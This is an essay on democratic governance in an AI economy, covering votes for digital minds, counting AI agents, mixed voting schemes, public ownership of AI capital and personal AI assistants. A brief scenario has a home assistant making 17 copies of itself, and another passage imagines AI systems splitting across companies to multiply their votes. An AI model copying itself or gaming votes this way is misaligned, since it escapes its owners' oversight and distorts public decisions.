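Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom take seriously the possibility that digital minds will have interests that matter morally, and perhaps more at stake than any human. But they think some rights, including the freedom to reproduce, would have to change for beings far more able to use them. They compare this to campaign spending laws, which limit how much speech a billionaire can buy. Applied to voting, their argument implies that a society can't safely allow unlimited copying and also give every copy a full vote. It could restrict copying, divide votes among copies or delay a new mind's right to vote.

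### How many AI systems are there?

All of these rules assume that someone can count digital minds. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) show how difficult this is with a story about a home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies work with AI agents from other companies, and some of those agents no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. There might have been one AI agent, or 18, or many more.

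Arbel and colleagues ask who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another by its lasting goals. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold property and could be sued, and none of its actions would count legally without its digital certificate. AI systems would have a reason to share an A-corp only with systems that had the same goals, because systems with different goals might waste its money.

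A-corps might work for lawsuits but would be a bad way to count voters. If each A-corp had one vote, AI systems with the same goals would have a reason to divide themselves among as many A-corps as they could afford. Connecting each system to its human owner is more useful for elections because officials could then count the owners and ignore the number of machines.

Proof of personhood does not help to tell AI voters apart either, because an AI system has no body to scan and costs almost nothing to copy, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The paper suggests identifying systems by features of their models, statements from their operators or a deposit of money. Requiring deposits would bring back votes by wealth. No current standard can guarantee that two AI voters are distinct.

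### Should only humans vote?

The simplest answer is to let only humans vote. Humans are easy to tell apart and slow to produce, so an owner of AI systems couldn't manufacture a majority. Developers also influence their systems' opinions, so even an AI system's sincere opinion might be its developer's. The law already reserves some roles for humans. Arbel and colleagues point out that Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be natural persons.

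However, a digital mind might have as much to lose from a bad law as a human does. Societies have often found convenient reasons to deny people the vote, and permanently barring digital minds from voting could repeat that mistake on a huge scale. Voters could pass laws to protect digital minds without giving them the vote, as they do for children, but digital minds would then depend on voters' goodwill.

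For now, the difficulty of counting digital minds is enough to justify an electorate of humans only. This is a reason to delay giving them the vote, but it doesn't imply that they don't matter. The argument would no longer apply if people found a reliable way to tell digital minds apart and control copying. Artificial wombs might still allow a human electorate to grow faster, but a voting age would give everyone else time to respond.

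### Decisions that affect the whole world

An electorate limited to humans still needs a rule for which humans can vote. A common principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. A narrower principle includes only people who have to obey the decision. For most laws, that means the people of one country, but a project that could disarm every other country would have power over everyone. Under either principle, all living people should have a say in such a project.

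Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition of democratic countries, for three reasons. The United States would probably refuse to give up so much power, and insisting on a global vote might lead it to build AGI alone. Forethought also thinks that including everyone would add fairly little. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. And most of the beings who matter, such as future people, animals and digital minds, would have no vote under either a coalition or a global vote.

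Forethought's most controversial reason is that a global electorate might favour authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people said government by a strong leader or the military would be a good system. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

The first reason is the strongest, because a fair plan can't protect anyone if nobody accepts it. The second depends on seeing representation mainly as a way to include a range of moral views. A coalition with several hundred million people might do that well, but more than 7 billion others would have no way to vote against a decision that harmed them. The survey is a reason to protect elections and courts from any majority, but people who like the idea of a strong leader wouldn't necessarily vote to abolish elections. Nearly a third of people in the likely member countries also liked that idea.

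Forethought proposes giving countries outside the project large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Those countries could do little if a project as powerful as the one Forethought imagines broke its promises.

Choosing people by lottery could give everyone an equal chance of a say without verifying 8 billion voters, because organisers would need to check the identities of only the people selected. In 2021 the Global Assembly, a citizens' meeting on climate change, chose 100 people from around the world by starting with random points on a population map. It could only advise governments. If a similar group had binding power over AGI, someone trying to buy a majority would need to win over only 51 people, so members would need strong protection from bribes and threats.

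## How can votes for people and votes for capital be combined?

Owners who control most of an economy might refuse to accept one person, one vote, and everyone else might refuse to be ruled by shareholders. A mixed system offers each side part of what it wants. But some mixtures leave a large owner nearly as powerful as before, and others let owners block any change in who owns what.

### Sharing part of the votes equally

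The simplest mixture divides a fraction a of all votes equally among people and the rest in proportion to capital. A group with a share p of the people and a share s of the capital then has this share of the votes:

v = ap + (1 − a)s

For one owner in a large country, p is almost zero, so the owner has a majority when

(1 − a)s > 1/2

The last column of this table uses the earlier example of owners who start as 1% of the people with 30% of the capital. Their capital grows by 10% a year and everyone else's by 5%.

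| Fraction of votes shared equally (a) | Capital one owner needs for a majority | Year in which the group gains a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 50% | 19 |
| 0.055 | Over 53% | 21 |
| 0.25 | Over 67% | 33 |
| 0.5 | Impossible | 117 |

Sharing a quarter of the votes equally delays the group's majority by 14 years but doesn't prevent it. If people share half of the votes equally, no single owner can have a majority. A group still can, because its members also hold some of the equally shared votes, but this group would need 99% of the capital.

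Suppose a fraction a of the votes is divided equally among people and the rest in proportion to wealth. The richest tenth of people worldwide own 75% of the wealth, so they would hold 0.1a + 0.75(1 − a) of the votes. They could outvote everyone else unless this is below one-half, which requires a to be more than about 0.385. If the votes for capital followed company shares instead, of which the richest tenth of American households own about 87%, a would have to be more than 0.48.

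An owner without a majority of the votes may still decide most outcomes. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, considers one voter with 20% of the votes and many small voters who share the rest equally. The large voter has 48% of the power on the Banzhaf index if there are 50 small voters, and 99.9% if there are 300. The index treats each small voter as if they were flipping a coin. Three hundred coin flips nearly always split close to evenly, so the large voter's 20% decides the result. An owner with 40% of the capital would have 20% of the votes even if a were 0.5.

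Another measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, gives the large voter only about 25% of the power in both cases. Small voters who share an interest, such as keeping their benefits, could easily defeat the large voter. The large voter's real power therefore depends on how well the small voters can organise.

### Basic votes at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has combined equal votes with votes based on money since the 1940s. Each of its 191 members has a quota, the amount of money it must provide. A country gets one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota, plus a number of "basic votes" that is the same for all members.

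For decades every country in the IMF had 250 basic votes. Together these were about 11% of all votes at first but only about 2% by the early 2000s, because quotas grew and the number of basic votes per country did not. The IMF's *Reform of Quota and Voice in the International Monetary Fund* (2008) proposed tripling the basic votes and then fixing their share at 5.502% of all votes. A mixed system for an AI economy would need the same protection. If equal votes started as half of the total and votes based on capital then grew tenfold, the equal votes' share would fall to 9%.

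Basic votes greatly increase the smallest members' share of the vote. Petróczy's figures imply that each country now has about 1,450 of them, while Nauru has only 1,480 votes in all. The United States has about 560 times as many votes as Nauru, but would have roughly 30,000 times as many if votes depended on quotas alone.

But basic votes hardly restrain the largest member, the United States. They reduce its share of the votes from about 17.4% to 16.5%, and Petróczy finds that it has 23.3% of the voting power when a simple majority decides. Raising the threshold to 58% would reduce its power to 16.9%, close to its share of the votes. However, only 26% of possible combinations of countries could then pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority.

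The IMF requires 85% of the votes for its most important decisions. Under this rule, the Banzhaf index gives the United States, Japan, China and Germany 2.9% of the power each. This is misleading, because the United States is the only country that can block such a decision alone. The four countries score equally because most combinations of countries that reach 85% only just do so, and would fall short if any large country left.

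The IMF's rules, as published by Justice Canada, require 85% of the votes for any change in quotas, so the country with the most to lose from a new formula can block it. In April 2026 the United States had still not ratified the latest general increase in quotas, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank. The same month, the IMF (2026) published principles for future reform that call for gradual change and no "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

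A report published by Boston University considers restoring basic votes to their original share. If a country used that share in a blended system, a single owner with just over 56% of the capital would still have a majority of the votes. Owners would have a strong incentive to resist increasing the share of basic votes later, so the share agreed at the start might last a very long time.

### Hamilton's sliding scale

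Another way to limit large owners is to give them fewer votes for each additional share. In 1790 Alexander Hamilton, the first American treasury secretary, had to decide how the shareholders of a new national bank should vote. His *Report on a National Bank* describes the bank as not merely private property but "a political machine of the greatest importance to the State". With one vote per share, a few rich people could have taken control of it. But Hamilton thought that one vote per shareholder would give large investors too little weight to protect their money. He preferred "a prudent mean" between the two, according to a passage quoted by Real Economics (2018), an economics blog.

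The U.S. Congress created the bank in 1791 with 25,000 shares at $400 each. Hamilton's scale worked like this:

| Shares owned | Votes | Shares per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 60 | 15 | 4 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 200 | 30 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 333 |

Nobody could cast more than 30 votes, so someone who owned 40% of the bank had no more votes than someone who owned 200 shares, or 0.8%.

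Many early American companies had similar rules. Hilt (2013), in *Shareholder voting rights in early American corporations*, studied companies founded in New York up to 1825 and found that the pattern of their voting rules fits the view that sliding scales helped protect small investors from a controlling shareholder.

Over the nineteenth century, companies moved to one share, one vote, a change that legal historians have studied closely (*Voting Rights in Corporate Governance*, 2024). The law professors Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler offer one explanation. Early companies often ran canals, toll roads and banks, and many of their shareholders were local merchants who needed the service. These merchants wanted limits on large holders' votes because a large investor with control could have overcharged them. Later, customers had other protection, such as competition and regulated prices,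 and no longer needed votes. Companies also wanted money from large investors, who were more willing to invest if they got votes.

If this explanation is right, the old rules may suit a dominant AI company better than they suit most modern companies. People who depended on one company for nearly everything would be like a merchant with only one canal. But the merchants owned shares. A sliding scale protects small shareholders from large ones, but it gives no votes to people who own no shares.

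It is also easy to evade, like Sweden's vote cap and the softer token rules. Someone with 10,000 shares in Hamilton's bank could have put 200 shares in the name of each of 50 relatives and employees and controlled 1,500 votes instead of 30.

The IMF has less trouble with this because a country can't easily pose as two. Its quota formula raises a measure of each country's economic size to the power 0.95, so a country 100 times larger than another gets about 79 times the calculated quota. Members could agree to even this very mild reduction only for a trial period of 20 years.

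### Requiring two majorities

Under a double majority, a measure passes only if two separately counted electorates both approve it. For most laws, the Council of the European Union needs the support of 55% of member countries, and those countries must contain 65% of the EU's population. A system for an AI economy could count citizens' votes twice, once equally and once weighted by the capital each citizen owns.

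The IMF already requires a similar double majority in rare cases. Changing its founding agreement takes the consent of three-fifths of its members, or 115 countries, holding 85% of the votes. Expelling a member takes a majority of countries holding 85% of the votes, according to an IMF table of special majorities.

Rapkin and Strand (2006), in *Reforming the IMF's Weighted Voting System*, proposed requiring a double majority, meaning a majority of countries and a majority of weighted votes, to better balance the equality of states with economic power. Dominique Strauss-Kahn supported the idea shortly before taking over the IMF in 2007. The Center for Global Development's *Put Double Majority Voting Back on the Table at the IMF* (2008) argues that rich countries would keep an effective veto but have to bargain with poorer ones to get anything passed.

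How officials count the second electorate can decide whether the reform achieves anything. At the time the IMF's 185 members shared 24 seats on its executive board. France had a seat to itself, while 24 African countries shared another, held by Rwanda. The Bretton Woods Project's *Double majority decision making at the IMF* (2007) compares two ways to count:

| Second majority | France | The 24 African countries together | Each of the 24 |
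|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per board seat | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.17% |
| One vote per country | 0.54% | 13% | 0.54% |

If each seat had one vote, rich countries would have most of the first count and half of the second. The Democratic Republic of the Congo would have a smaller share of the second count than the 0.25% it had of the existing weighted votes.

Counting countries has a different weakness: India would count the same as Nauru. The 96 members with the fewest votes today together hold less than a tenth of the total, but they could block any measure that needed a majority of countries. This kind of double majority gives power to governments, whose citizens may or may not benefit.

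The IMF has not adopted double majorities for ordinary decisions, and its 2026 principles for reform do not mention them. The Atlantic Council, a think-tank, has published a version of double majorities that would also cap the weighted votes so that no single country had a veto. The United States could veto that change under the present rules.

### A veto protects whatever already exists

A double majority gives both sides the same power to block a new law. When they disagree, the existing law stays in force, which helps whoever is happy with it.

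Suppose the five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150 can change a tax only with a majority counted by heads and a majority counted by income. If there is no tax, the three poorest want one of 40%, but the richest person has 60% of the income and blocks it. If the 40% tax already exists, the richest person wants to repeal it, but the three poorest have a majority of heads and block the repeal.

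Every tax rate from 0 to 40% would be stable in this example. The richest person would veto any increase, and the three poorest would veto any cut. A rate above 40% would come down, because the three richest people hold a majority of both kinds of vote. The double-majority rule therefore does almost nothing to determine how much to redistribute, and the rate depends on which law people passed before they adopted the rule.

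Delay can also favor the owners of capital. If people lost their jobs to AI while taxes on capital were low, they would need a new law quickly, while the owners could wait. In the example of the growing bloc, the owners could veto a tax from year 19 on. They couldn't pass laws alone, but their share of the capital would keep growing under the existing ones.

A constitution could change this by setting a different default for when the two sides disagree. For example, it could set a tax on capital that rises automatically with capital's share of income, unless majorities on both sides vote to stop it. Owners would then need the public's support to stop the tax, and the public would no longer need the owners' consent to impose it. But owners would foresee this and might refuse to sign the constitution.

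Britain once had something close to a veto for capital. In 1909 the House of Lords, where large landowners were powerful, rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. The Lords accepted it after an election, and in 1911 they gave up their veto over taxes because the government had threatened to have the King appoint hundreds of new lords who would outvote them. The public could remove the veto because the country had a way around it, but a written double majority might not provide one.

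Letting owners of capital delay laws would be safer than giving them a veto. After 1911, Britain's House of Lords could delay most laws for about two years but could not stop them. A similar power would give owners time to argue that a tax would do damage, and voters time to change their minds.

### Two houses online and two halves of a board

Optimism, a blockchain network, has tried to combine votes by wealth with votes by person by dividing power between two houses. Members of the Token House vote in proportion to their tokens, while each member of the Citizens' House has one vote and cannot sell it. At first, the Token House decided on technical upgrades and the Citizens' House decided on rewards for useful projects. The citizens later gained the power to veto upgrades.

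Unlike in ordinary token voting, somebody who buys a majority of the tokens still has to face a second electorate. This is an example of the second vote that Bennett and colleagues recommend. But whoever controls the admission of citizens can control the second house without buying any tokens, and in the early years the organisation or its existing members selected most of the citizens.

Large German companies combine votes for people and votes for capital on one board. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers choose half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers, and shareholders choose the other half. If the board is tied, its chair can cast a second vote, and the shareholders' side can usually choose the chair. Workers therefore have a lot of influence, but the shareholders' side can usually win if its members vote together.

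An AI company might have very few employees, and they might own many of its shares. Users or citizens, rather than employees, could elect the half of the board that shareholders don't. If the company supplied much of a country's work, this would give the public some influence over decisions that no legislature had foreseen. But if shareholders kept the deciding vote, the public could affect the outcome only when shareholders disagreed among themselves.

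### Separate jobs for voters and shareholders

Most democracies already combine the two principles by using them for different things. Citizens elect the people who make laws, and shareholders elect the people who run companies within those laws. This lets investors judge a factory by its likely profits, while still letting people who own nothing vote to tax those profits or ban dangerous products.

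The arrangement relies on keeping companies from taking over politics. Owners can gain political power through informal influence, and AI companies can also gain it by doing the government's work. If a company's system decided who received benefits, its managers' training choices could affect those decisions more than the law the system was supposed to apply. The legislature could demand access to the system and the right to change it, but it would need experts who did not depend on the company.

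Another response is to leave shareholders in charge and change who the shareholders are. If everyone owned the same amount, votes by capital and votes by people would give the same result.

### Cash, public funds or shares for everyone

Trammell and Ho compare the main plans for sharing income after AGI by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces it. At one end is private charity, where the owners decide everything. The other plans give citizens progressively more control:

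| Plan | What citizens get | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Private owners, within the law |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares and their dividends | Citizens, if their shares have votes |
| Universal basic capital with shut-off rights | Shares, and a device that can stop particular machines | Citizens, directly |

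Under a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. If a company moves abroad, those politicians lose much of their power over it. A public fund that owns shares in the company keeps receiving dividends and voting wherever the company moves. Alaska's public fund pays residents a dividend, while Norway's helps pay for public services.

Basic capital removes the government from the middle, so a new government can't cut people's income just by changing the budget. Trammell and Ho ask why the state should hand out capital when people could buy it with their basic income. They give three possible reasons:

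- People might save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state.
- Wide ownership might protect everyone by making it harder for a few owners to dominate politics, so each person's shares would also benefit their neighbours.
- A large investor can do some things more cheaply than millions of small ones, such as buying into private companies.

The last reason favours a public fund over separate accounts, and so does the difficulty of getting small shareholders to vote. Suppose citizens own 60% of a company in equal amounts and a few investors own 40%. If only a tenth of the citizens vote, they vote only 6% of the shares and the investors win easily. Turnout in online organisations is often below 10%. A public fund could vote all 60% together. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than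 scattered shares.

But whoever ran that fund would control the company. If a president could appoint the fund's managers, the danger would be the same as with nationalisation. An independent board would reduce this danger, and so would letting citizens decide, with one vote each, how the fund votes on important questions.

### How much capital would people need?

Suppose a government took a fraction u of every company's shares, divided them equally among all citizens, and left the rest with their current owners. A group with a fraction p of the people and a fraction s of the original shares would then hold pu + (1 − u)s of all shares, which is the same formula as for blended votes. Giving everyone equal shares in 5% of the economy would therefore spread shareholder votes only about as much as basic votes do at the IMF. To stop the richest tenth of Americans from having a majority, the government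 would have to distribute about 48% of all shares.

Current proposals are much smaller. Sam Altman's reported plan would give American public funds 5% of each leading AI company. At the press estimate of Anthropic's value, a 5% stake would be worth about $75 billion, or $220 per American. If that stake earned 3% a year, each person would get less than $7 annually. People could live on the proceeds only if the plan covered far more companies or the companies became far more valuable.

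Public stakes of this size are not new. Hamilton wanted the government to be able to buy up to $2 million of shares in the national bank, a fifth of the total.

A government could build up a larger holding gradually. If every company issued new shares equal to 3% of its existing ones each year and gave them to the public, the public's stake would pass 48% in year 23. Swedish trade unions proposed something similar in the 1970s, under which large companies would put a fifth of their profits into new shares for worker-controlled funds. Businesses strongly opposed the plan. The government introduced a much weaker version in the 1980s, and a later government abolished it.

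Once people had their shares, they might sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and managers and investors gained control of much of the economy. Even if citizens sold only 4% of their remaining shares to rich investors each year, they would have less than half left after 17 years.

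To keep ownership wide, a government could ban people from selling their shares, and Trammell and Ho note that it could also limit how much people borrow against future payments. These rules would restrict how people use their own property, and someone with an urgent need might resent them. But a society that relied on wide ownership to protect its politics would have a good reason to ban sales, since each sale would also weaken the position of people who had kept their shares.

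A government could also hand out shares without votes. These would provide the same income but leave control with the existing owners.

### The right to switch machines off

Shares protect people only while courts and companies honour them. Trammell and Ho therefore consider giving each citizen physical control over some valuable machines, through a device that can direct, shut down or destroy them. They present this as an extreme case to illustrate what control could mean, and warn that the risks would be immense.

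Giving each citizen control of an equal part of the country's computing power is meant to replace the strike. Workers can make a government listen by stopping work, and people whose labour nobody needs could stop machines instead. If a tenth of citizens switched off their part, output might fall by about a tenth. They would lose income too, as strikers do, so they would have a reason not to do it lightly.

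Strikers can't usually destroy a power station, however. A criminal or a foreign government that gained control of a million switches could hold the country to ransom, and shutting down a hospital's systems could kill people. It would be much safer to allow only temporary shutdowns and exclude essential services, though a strike has little force if it hurts nobody. Owners could also build new machines without switches. Inspectors would have to find them, and would need the backing of a government that still answered to the public.

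### An AI system for every person

People might also protect themselves if each had their own powerful AI system, which could explain laws, negotiate contracts and warn them about manipulation. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, distinguishes this from having everyone vote on what one superintelligence should do. A single system would impose the majority's wishes on everyone, while separate systems would let people pursue their own goals.

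The difficulty is getting there. A company that built superintelligence first would have to give it away voluntarily, when keeping it might bring enormous power. Dickens sketches a gradual approach:

1. Everyone gets an AI assistant that is clever but not superintelligent.
2. Developers make a small improvement, too small for the new system to defeat all the existing ones combined.
3. Everyone gets the new system, and the process repeats.

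If a developer refused to share at the third step, everyone else's assistants would oppose the developer, who would lose. Dickens gives the plan a 1% to 10% chance of working and would much rather pause the development of advanced AI.

How small the improvements must be depends on who owns the computers. Suppose a developer has a share k of the world's computing power, and its new system gets r times as much done with the same computing power as the old one. If strength is simply the amount of work that each side's systems can do, the developer can overpower everyone else when

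r > (1 − k)/k

With 10% of the computing power, the developer needs a system more than nine times as good. With 25%, the system must be more than three times as good, and with half, any improvement is enough. Giving everyone the same software would therefore do little to balance power if a few companies kept most of the hardware. It would do even less if the assistants ran on those companies' computers, since the companies could switch them off.

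Wide access also brings dangers. If attacking is easier than defending, as it may be with biological weapons, a few malicious people could use their personal systems to do catastrophic damage. Dickens adds that many superintelligent systems with different goals might threaten or fight one another, and that animals and digital minds would have no assistants to defend their interests.

The plan would also need strict limits on how fast companies improved their systems, monitoring of advanced chips, and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who cheated. Countries would need a binding agreement to enforce all this, and Dickens doubts it would be easier to reach than an agreement to stop.
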